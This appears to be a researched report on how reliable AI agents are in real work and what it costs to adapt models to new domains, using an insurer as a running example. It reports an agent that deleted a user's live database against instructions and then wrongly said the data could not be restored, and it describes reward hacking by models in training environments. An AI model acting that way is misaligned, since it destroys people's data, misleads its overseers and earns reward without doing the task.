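Companies have used language models in customer service in two ways. The evidence is much better for the first, in which the model suggests replies and an employee decides what to send. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support workers as their company introduced such a tool. Workers with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

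When the model talks to customers directly, most of the published figures come from companies that use or sell these systems. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in the first month, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company's focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

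Success stories like Klarna's first announcement are a selected sample. If a support agent works well at 30 of the 100 companies that install it, and half of those 30 publicise it, the public sees 15 successes and no failures. The public would also see 15 successes if the agent worked well at 90 companies and one in six of them publicised it. Published successes show that success is possible, but readers can't tell from their number whether the success rate is 30% or 90%. The missing market leaders in the Vals AI test create a similar problem.

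A "resolution rate", the usual measure in this industry, is also a poor guide to errors. It normally counts conversations that end without a handover to an employee, so it can include customers who gave up and customers who left satisfied with a false answer. Jake Moffatt accepted such an answer in 2022, when Air Canada's website chatbot told him he could book a full-price flight after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

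Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument, held the company responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. An airline could cover quite a few awards of that size with what it saves on staff, and it pays nothing for mistakes that customers never challenge.

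### Who is liable for a false answer?

A German ruling goes further, because the people harmed were not customers. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) ruled on complaints from two related publishing companies about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with a word for "scam", which Google itself suggested, the summary described the company as a scam that lured people into unwanted subscriptions and changed its name to avoid detection.

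The model had confused the publishers with other firms. None of the linked pages made the connection, and the page that Google listed as the main source did not mention the publishers at all. The publishers complained to Google on February 2, and a similar summary appeared eight days later.

German law limits search engines' liability for the content of other people's websites. The court held that this protection did not apply because Google's summary had its own wording and structure and contained claims found in none of its sources. The court therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement. Google objected that users could check the links. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not remove liability for it, and that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. It added that Google could have compared the summary with the linked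 pages itself.

The German ruling against Google is an interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and it awards no damages. This kind of claim does not depend on fault, so it is no defence that the summaries are usually accurate. Google told reporters that "the overwhelming majority" of its summaries are accurate and has announced an appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Because the publishers had already complained, the judges left some room for a narrower rule, under which a company must check a summary only after someone complains.

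Four days later a Berlin court reached a different result. A perfume maker had sued over Google's AI summaries, which recommended cheaper imitations of its scents, but the court declined to treat the summaries as Google's own advertising. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from a law firm, presents the two rulings as markedly different views of what a search company does. SKW Schwarz, another law firm, thinks in *KI Flash* (2026) that they can be reconciled. In Berlin, every statement in the summary linked to a search result that supported it, while in Munich the damaging claims had no source. On that reading, a company's legal risk grows as its summaries move further beyond their sources. SKW Schwarz also warns that a summary with no invented claims may count as the company's own statement if it evaluates the search results independently.

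For premise 4, the Munich approach would mean that operators keep paying for the errors that remain. Techdirt quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unviable. That depends on how often the errors happen and how much each one costs, and an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim faces a much larger bill than Air Canada did.

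### Software

Programmers can run AI-written code to see whether it fails, an advantage that lawyers and support staff lack. They have also taken up AI faster than most. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, although more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). The most common complaint was about answers that were almost right.

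Correcting almost-right code takes time, and people can misjudge how much. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for the research organisation METR. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on only some tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

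That result describes the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to those of late 2026. When METR repeated the experiment, many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so leaving them out would make AI look less useful than it was. The best lesson from the first trial is that users' impressions of their own productivity are poor evidence, because users were wrong even about whether AI had made them more or less productive.

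By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company said about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure measures how much of the work people still take part in, even at a company with excellent models and a great deal of practice, rather than how often the AI fails. It would include changes where a programmer added one line, rewrote half the code, or gave directions that any colleague would also have needed. The other 12% of changes are not necessarily free of errors.

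When an agent can change live systems, a mistake may cause damage before any test runs. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand companies, although he had told it to make no further changes. It also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, a precaution that software teams have long taken with human programmers. News of the incident spread widely because it was so dramatic, and like the court cases, it does not show how often such failures happen.

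### Tests across many occupations

The results from the four fields can't be ranked against one another. The Stanford team counted answers with a false or unsupported statement, the Nairobi trial counted clinicians' mistakes, and the customer service and programming studies measured speed. Researchers have to give the same model comparable tasks in each field to find out whether it is more reliable in one than in another.

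OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared the model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

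This measures quality rather than reliability. Experts can prefer a well-presented report that contains an error, and an 83% score doesn't show how bad the other 17% are. The tasks also come with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas much of an employee's skill is in finding out what the client wants and where the files are.

The published scores for the same model vary widely between occupations, but some of that variation is noise. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks for others to use, which is only five per occupation. A model with an even chance of matching the professional on each task would, by luck alone, match on at most one or at least four of the five tasks in about 16 of the 44 occupations. It would look excellent in some fields and poor in others, even though it was equally able in all of them. Scores like these are therefore not a sound basis for a firm to choose the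 occupations where it can trust a model.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) widens the coverage with GDPWorks, a set of 83 further tasks that brings the total to 80 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The new tasks are more demanding, with a median expert time of four hours, compared with 2.34 hours for GDPval, and six reference files instead of one. With only two or three tasks per occupation it covers, the new set is better for testing systems on long tasks than for comparing fields.

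A second test from October 2025 had a very different outcome. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) used 240 real freelance projects from 23 domains, such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The best agent produced work that a client would accept in fewer than 3% of them. The few successes were mainly in audio and image work, writing, and collecting data from the web.

The two tests were published within weeks of each other, when the leading models were much the same, so progress can't explain the gap between 47.6% and 3%. The gap comes from differences in the tasks and in how the results were judged. The freelance projects were much longer, taking a human a median of 11.5 hours, and many required video, 3D models or several files that fit together. A client also rejects a project with one serious flaw, whereas an expert comparing two documents may still prefer the flawed one. The 3% score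 is for agents that are now more than a year old and should not be used to describe current ones. The comparison still shows how much a score depends on which part of an occupation researchers test.

### How organisations run agents

Companies that use agents daily seem reluctant to let them work unsupervised for long. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined a survey of 306 practitioners with detailed interviews about 20 deployed systems. It found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% were evaluated mainly by people. The practitioners named reliability as their biggest challenge, particularly ensuring and measuring the correctness of an agent's work.

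The survey supports the argument's conclusion that reliable deployment lags behind capability, but it is evidence against one common version of premise 2. About 70% of the systems used a ready-made model with written instructions and unchanged weights. If every domain needed its own training data, far fewer of these systems would exist. Most of the recurring work that the practitioners describe is checking. Somebody who knows the field has to decide whether each result is good enough, and often has to keep doing so after launch.

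The researchers asked about agents that organisations had already built, most of them deployed or close to it, so projects that companies abandoned are largely missing. Those that failed may have been in harder domains, or in domains where instructions alone were not enough. The ten-step limit also dates from 2025. Newer models can work for much longer without help, and some companies have probably loosened the limit since. An insurer would have reason to loosen it more slowly than a software company, because mistakes in insurance are harder to notice.

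## What data does it take to adapt a model to a new domain, and what does it cost?

Most of the deployed agents in the 2025 survey ran on a ready-made model with written instructions, which is the cheapest way to adapt a model to a domain. The most expensive way requires thousands of expert-written tasks and a working imitation of the domain's software. Companies have good reason to start with the cheap methods, because they have to try them to learn which problems remain.

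### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The insurer asks an experienced claims handler to write down the rules for deciding claims and pick some solved cases to include in the prompt. The handler tests the instructions on sample claims and rewrites any that the model misunderstood. Current models accept far longer prompts than GPT-3 did, so the handler can include more cases. The work takes days or weeks and doesn't require training a model.

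Prompt instructions work well for setting the format, tone and order of steps, and Penda Health used them to fit its tool to Kenyan practice. They fail when nobody can write down the knowledge a task requires. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect argues that expertise built up over decades is "almost impossible to replicate in a short prompt". His company sells training tools, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but an insurance adjuster's sense of which repair quotes are inflated does seem hard to write down. Examples in a prompt may also make a model do worse when they concern facts it does not know, according to evidence cited in *Gradual Learning* (2024).

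### Retrieval from the domain's documents

For retrieval, the insurer gathers its policy wordings, and someone who knows the business removes outdated versions. Software then splits the documents into passages and indexes them so that it can find the passages most similar to each new claim. The insurer needs every relevant document but no example answers, so most of the labour is sorting files.

Retrieval supplies private facts and facts that change. If the insurer revises a policy on Monday, it can replace the document and the system will use the new wording on Tuesday. But the search can miss the right passage, and the model can misread a passage it is given. The legal research tools in the Stanford study still hallucinated even though they could retrieve real judgments. Documents also leave a lot out. For example, a policy may cover "sudden" damage without explaining how the insurer treats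 a pipe that dripped for a week.

### Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses material like the insurer's past decisions on dripping pipes. If good records exist, staff select them, remove the bad decisions and set some aside for testing. Otherwise, experts have to write the answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about these workers, follows Katya, a former journalist hired by Mercor, which sells training data made by experts. Several hundred people on her project invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it.

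A current model can already read a claim and write a letter, so a few thousand cases may be enough to teach it one insurer's practices. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2026. They report that fine-tuning suits work where good examples are easy to produce but results are hard to grade reliably by automatic means.

Fine-tuning makes a model's style and judgments more consistent. The model also learns any errors in the examples, so if an insurer has been refusing valid claims, a model trained on its past decisions will refuse them too. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when the examples are harmless.

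### When the examples contain new facts

Worked answers often include facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on such answers affects a model. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

To test which facts the model could already recall, the researchers put each question to it in ten different prompts, recording its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They labelled a fact unknown if none of these answers was correct, as happened with 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of examples with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on questions outside its training set. A copy could answer those only from what it had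 learned before fine-tuning, so lower accuracy meant that fine-tuning had made it more prone to hallucinate.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all. A copy trained only on unknown facts then scored 25.8% on the test, down from 37.5% at the earlier stopping point. Of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with every prompt, this copy got only 55.8% right.

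Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to their results:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half the facts in the set are known and half are unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and falls to 36.4% once it also learns the unknown half.

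As a remedy, the paper suggests stopping training early or filtering out the facts the model doesn't know. But filtering should not leave only the facts the model knows best, because copies trained on those scored 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for copies trained on facts the model sometimes got right. *Gradual Learning* also explores fine-tuning on partly mastered knowledge.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two later explanations of the effect. The first is that a model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it saw attached to unfamiliar training examples. If so, a developer could teach the model to abstain by labeling those examples "I don't know". The second is that a newly learned answer becomes more probable everywhere, including where it is irrelevant. The paper also notes that earlier studies mixed different kinds of knowledge,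 which its own experiments separate, and mostly tested questions answered from memory.

The study tested PaLM 2-S, a 2023 model, on trivia questions, which are very different from insurance claims. The insurer can probably avoid much of the problem by attaching the relevant policy wording to each worked case, so that the model learns to apply the text it is given instead of memorising it. The study is a good reason to use retrieval for facts and fine-tuning for behaviour.

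### Continued pretraining on domain text

A developer that wants the model to absorb a field's knowledge can resume pretraining on text from that field. The developer collects documents, removes duplicates and junk, and trains the model to predict them. Nobody has to write answers, but the training takes an enormous amount of text. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that Meta used a trillion tokens (fragments of text) for this stage of a recent coding model. They expect that OpenAI uses five to ten times as many.

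An insurer with 10,000 policies of 20,000 words each has about 270 million tokens of text, less than 0.03% of Meta's total. Continued pretraining therefore makes more sense for a field such as programming or biology than for one company. It can give a model broad knowledge and a more recent cutoff date, and it prepares the model for later training. It doesn't show the model how to do a job, and the developer has to repeat it for each new base model.

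### How developers build a reinforcement-learning environment

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and experts supply the problems and a way to score the answers. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, who heads Mercor, described how a legal environment was built. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a real project and outlined the emails, messages and files it would have produced. Language models helped fill in the documents, and Mercor loaded them into imitations of Google's office software. In one task, the model has to work out an oil tanker company's maximum liability from the files.

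Each task also needs a grader. In programming, the grader can run tests on the finished code. In a mock claims desk, it could check whether the right amount reached the right customer. For a legal memo, an expert writes a rubric listing what a good answer must contain, and a second model uses it to score each attempt.

The builders then have to make sure that a high score means good work. Models often find ways to earn the reward without doing the task (reward hacking). A coding model may find a programmer's later fix in the project's history and copy it. If 80% of the claims in the insurer's mock desk deserve payment and the grader checks only the decision, a model can score 80% by approving every claim. Mercor tests a rubric by having the model attempt a task ten times and checking, partly by hand, whether the scores match the quality of the work. One founder told Barber and Denain that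 this takes "many many iterations".

Task difficulty matters because training compares a model's attempts at the same task, and it learns nothing from the comparison if all of them fail or all succeed. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. With a 2% success rate and 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer may discard the task and move on to harder ones.

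Programming has an advantage over other domains because builders can automate much of the work of creating training tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project, SWE-rebench, that began with 450,000 code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub. Software kept a change only if it made some failing tests pass and broke nothing else. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

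Graders can still be wrong after a lot of checking. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), a check of 138 tasks in the widely used coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified found serious problems in 59.4% of them. OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark. The 138 tasks may not be typical of the whole set, but a model trained on tasks with such problems would be rewarded for the wrong things.

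Foody reported that Mercor trained GLM 4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, on 1,800 professional tasks, using about $500,000 of computing. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. That is a large gain, but the model still failed nearly three-quarters of the time, and the result comes from the company that sells the tasks.

### Prices

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that developers should spend about as much on a task as on the computing needed to learn from it. They assumed 64 attempts per task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $7.50 an attempt and $480 a task. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Their company, Mechanize, sells expensive tasks, and they valued computing at the price customers pay, which is well above the developer's own cost. But they predicted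 that prices would reach a few thousand dollars a task within about a year, and for coding they were right. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, wrote in July 2026 that laboratories would pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed imitation of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
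| Typical task, around the start of 2026 | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Decent coding task, July 2026 | Over $5,000 | Kan and colleagues |
| Computing for one task in one training run | $480 (forecast) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Record of a user's actions, China, November 2026 | ¥1,000 to ¥3,000 (about $150 to $440) | 虎嗅网 |

Two founders told Barber and Denain that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to a task or environment. This matters for the critics' argument because a supplier that sells the same legal tasks to five developers can spread the cost among them.

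### Who sells the data, and how much laboratories spend

The three market leaders, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each had annualised revenue above $1 billion by July 2026, according to Kan and colleagues, while newer firms such as Fleet and Mechanize had about $100 million. Mercor's experts logged 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, and their average rate had recently passed $100 an hour. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing the technology news outlet The Information, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

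Some of the sellers' claims are hard to reconcile. Foody said that certain laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and gave $2,000 as an example price for a task. At that price, one such laboratory would spend $100 million a month, almost exactly Mercor's average monthly revenue from all its customers in the first half of 2026. Either most of those tasks cost much less than $2,000, or purchases on that scale are very recent.

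Estimates of total spending vary even more. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small. That September, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. But *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the investment firm Wing VC, put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis analysts expected the leading laboratories' combined data budgets for the year to exceed $10 billion, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese translation of their discussion.

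The $10 billion is a forecast of budgets. The suppliers that Kan and colleagues name have a combined annualised revenue of just over $4 billion, so reaching the forecast would require a lot of growth, many other suppliers, or a great deal of work inside the laboratories. Meta, for example, has assigned about 3,000 engineers to build tasks and environments full-time. Chinese laboratories also buy from American firms. Forbes estimated that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with them, though that figure covers more than environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

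Even $10 billion for data would be modest next to the cost of computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The leading developers can afford to buy data for a great many domains, while an insurer or a hospital has to justify the expense from savings in one domain.

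### A worked example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 2,000 solved cases in each new domain. If an expert needs half an hour per case and charges $100 an hour, each domain would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000, and fifty domains would cost $5 million. Andrew Ng's custom projects were worth $1 million to $5 million each, so on these assumptions the cases for one domain would cost at most a tenth as much as one of his projects.

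The sum changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes the original example in one way.

| Assumption | One domain | Fifty domains |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $100,000 | $5 million |
| AI drafts each case and an expert corrects it in ten minutes | $33,000 | $1.7 million |
| A supplier organises the work and keeps a third of the price | $150,000 | $7.5 million |
| Experts replace a fifth of the cases in each of the next four years | $180,000 | $9 million |
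| The experts charge $300 an hour | $300,000 | $15 million |
| Each case is a complex task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour | $3 million | $150 million |

The time per case affects the cost most. Foody described a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour to explain how Mercor sets its prices, and 2,000 such tasks would cost 30 times as much as the original example. The costs that optimists picture (the second row) and critics picture (the last row) can therefore both be realistic. Neither row includes computing. At Mercor's rate of $500,000 for 1,800 tasks, reinforcement learning would add about $560,000 per domain.

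### Upkeep, privacy and scarce experts

Data goes out of date as working methods change. Kan and colleagues note that a good coding task in July 2026 would involve directing several agents at once, which hardly anyone did seven months earlier. Insurance changes more slowly, but any new policy wording can make old decisions misleading as examples. Data also becomes less useful as models improve, because a model learns little from tasks it nearly always solves.

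Privacy rules can prevent the best examples from being used. Claims files contain names, addresses and medical details, and removing them at ten minutes a case and $40 an hour would add about $13,000 to the cost of the original example. If the law or the insurer's policy keeps the files inside the company, outside experts can't help, and the insurer's own claims handlers must do the 1,000 hours of work, which is half a year for one person.

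Data sent to a supplier can be stolen. In March 2026, hackers stole an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that this included contractors' passport scans and records of how Meta builds its training systems. Foody told Lazarus that every leading laboratory had since expanded its business with Mercor. That is hard to reconcile with *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), which reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

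Experts are scarce, and most have other jobs, which limits the hours they can work. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Together with its total for the second quarter, that suggests each works six or seven hours a week. At that pace, ten specialists would need about 15 weeks to prepare the insurer's cases. But one founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't especially hard to find, and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work.

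Poor checking can waste the whole purchase. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth ¥5 million that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price fell to ¥1.5 to ¥3 an item. The first 5% of the delivery was careful work and the rest was padding. Large buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't. An insurer buying 2,000 cases is unlikely to have the staff or computing power for such tests.

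### Data that AI writes or grades

Language models already do part of this work by filling mock offices with documents, drafting answers for experts to correct, and scoring attempts against rubrics. A strong model can also produce worked answers to train a smaller one, which then does the job more cheaply.

The savings are largest where something other than a model can check the result. In one method that Kourabi and Patel describe, a language model inserts bugs into working software, and the builders keep a bug only if it makes at least one test fail, so no expert has to read it. In computer security, Foody said, one agent can attack a system while another defends it, and the outcome determines the score.

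Most professional work has no such check. Foody said that a developer trying to improve Anthropic's Fable model can't rely on Fable to write the rubric for its own mistakes, because half of the criteria might be wrong. His company sells human expertise and benefits from this claim, but the reasoning is sound, because if a model lacks the knowledge that an exclusion applies, its rubric won't include a check for it.

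Recordings of people at work may further reduce the need for experts. Kan and colleagues report that a language model can draft nearly the whole rubric from thousands of recordings of people doing much the same task. A person still reviews the draft and decides how much each point counts. An insurer that already logs what its claims handlers do on screen could collect these recordings cheaply, if its staff and lawyers agreed.

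Cheaper checking also lets some errors through. Suppose AI drafts decisions for all 2,000 of the insurer's cases, 10% of the drafts are wrong, and a hurried expert misses a quarter of the errors. Fifty wrong decisions then enter the training data. The insurer saves about $67,000, but whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what the model learns from those fifty cases.

### Which costs come back with each domain

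A company pays only once for some things it uses in every domain, such as the base model, the training software and the imitations of common office programs. OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, which it can reuse for future models, according to Kourabi and Patel. For each new domain, the company pays again for solved cases, rubrics and expert review, and it needs a new set of test cases even where the model needs no training. It also pays for upkeep every year.

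If F is the cost paid once, d the cost of starting a domain, u its yearly upkeep and T the number of years of upkeep, the average cost per domain for n domains is:

F/n + d + uT

Suppose the company spends $1.8 million on six detailed software imitations, then $100,000 on each domain's cases and $20,000 a year on replacing them, for four years. The total is $1.98 million for one domain, and the average is $216,000 per domain for fifty. Adding more domains lowers the average further, but never below the $180,000 that each domain costs by itself. Premise 3 is right that the cost recurs, but in this example $1.8 million of the first domain's $1.98 million is spent only once. The per-domain cost d will fall only if experts become faster or the model needs fewer cases because of what it learned in other domains.

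The number of domains depends on how narrowly each is defined. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States and argues that an agent also has to learn how each company does the work. Adapting a model to 800 occupations at $100,000 each would cost $80 million, less than Mercor took in during an average month in early 2026. A few developers could pay that and sell the resulting model to everyone. If each of 1,000 insurers also needed its own 2,000 cases, adapting models to insurance claims alone would cost $100 million, and each insurer would have to pay its own share.

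## Can general training replace data from each domain?

Whether the insurer needs 2,000 solved cases of its own depends on how much a model can carry over from training in other fields. Finance provided an early test. In 2023 the data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, on financial and general text, and it did better on financial tasks than earlier models. A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4, a general model, and of small models trained for a single task.

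The scores below are out of 100. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give F1, which falls if a model misses correct answers or adds wrong ones.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging tone in news and social media posts | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
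| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about company accounts | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task here except finding names, but the small models beat GPT-4 on names and headlines. The best model at finding names used a statistical method older than language models. It scored 83 after training on agreements like those in the test and 17 after training on general text, so most of its score depended on training data from the right domain.

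The comparison does not isolate the value of financial data, because Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have scored higher due to its size, and OpenAI has never published what it was trained on. The scores do show that a bank in 2023 would usually have done better to pay for access to the strongest general model than to build a weaker one specialized in finance.

The results in medicine were similar. Med-PaLM 2, which Google fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Later in 2023, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 without changing its weights. For each question, their software added similar ones from the exam's practice set to the prompt. This still required medical data, but adding it to the prompt costs less than fine-tuning on it.

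General products have remained competitive since then. ChatGPT performed about as well as three legal research products in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a market dominated by models that try to "do it all". It names two prominent exceptions, both in programming. One is OpenAI's Codex models, and the other is Cursor's Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Cursor trains Tab on its own records of which suggestions users accept, and few other companies have so much data about one small task.

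It has also become harder to say what counts as a general model. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model's skill at office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". When such a model beats a specialised one, the advantage may still come from domain data that the developer has already used in training.

### Does practice in one field improve another?

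Controlled experiments can separate the two influences. Researchers take one model, train it in a single field and test it in others.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics alone. After reinforcement learning, one copy's average on four maths tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its average also rose from about 30% to 51% on four tests of science, programming, planning and medical knowledge, and from 45.7% to 53.2% on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. They trained another copy on the same problems by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions, and its average on the tests that need little reasoning fell to 21.1%.

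Some of this apparent transfer probably comes from how the researchers tested the untrained model. About two-thirds of the gain in the science, programming, planning and medical group comes from ACPBench, a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 66.1% for the same base model trained on maths problems from the earlier study, but 54.3% for the untrained model. A model fresh from pretraining often words its answers in a way that a grader can't read, and any training that teaches it to give readable answers will then look like transfer.

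The 2026 study also gave the maths problems to Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that had already been through post-training. Of 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
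| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Use of tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Qwen improved more when its training included problems from the tested domain. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, training on 48,000 maths problems raised its score from 21.0% to 23.6%. Adding 5,000 programming problems raised it to 30.2%.

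Cheng, Huang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing 16 answers from Qwen before and after maths practice on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. They propose that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that practice makes it favour the strategies that worked on the training problems. In their simplified mathematical version, a fully trained model picks only among the favoured strategies, in the same proportions as before. On a new task, its chance of picking a strategy that works is:

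P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

Both probabilities describe the untrained model. Suppose it calculates for 50% of claims, compares the policy with the facts for 30%, and asks for missing documents for 20%, and that maths practice favours only calculating and comparing. If a claim can be settled only by calculation, the chance that the model takes a suitable approach rises from 50% to 62.5% (50/80). If a claim can be settled only by asking for documents, that chance falls from 20% to zero. On this account, transfer improves performance in fields where the same habits work and harms it in fields where they don't.

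Practice can also make a model more reliable in the field it practises. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, practice raised the share that Qwen solved in a single attempt from 73.0% to 87.1%. The share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell slightly, from 97.8% to 96.6%. This is a good trade for a company that needs every attempt to work.

### Fields that pretraining barely covers

A domain may benefit more from training on other domains if it appeared often in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained separate copies of older Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains. Maths, programming and science improved readily even when a copy was trained on another domain. Logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions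 about tables improved substantially only with training in the same domain.

The researchers think that the web contains plenty of maths, code and science, so training of almost any kind can bring out a model's knowledge of them. An insurer's claims spreadsheets and private codes are more like the neglected fields. But a copy trained on all six fields at once roughly matched or beat the specialised copies. A developer may therefore be able to cover many domains in one training run if it has some data from each.

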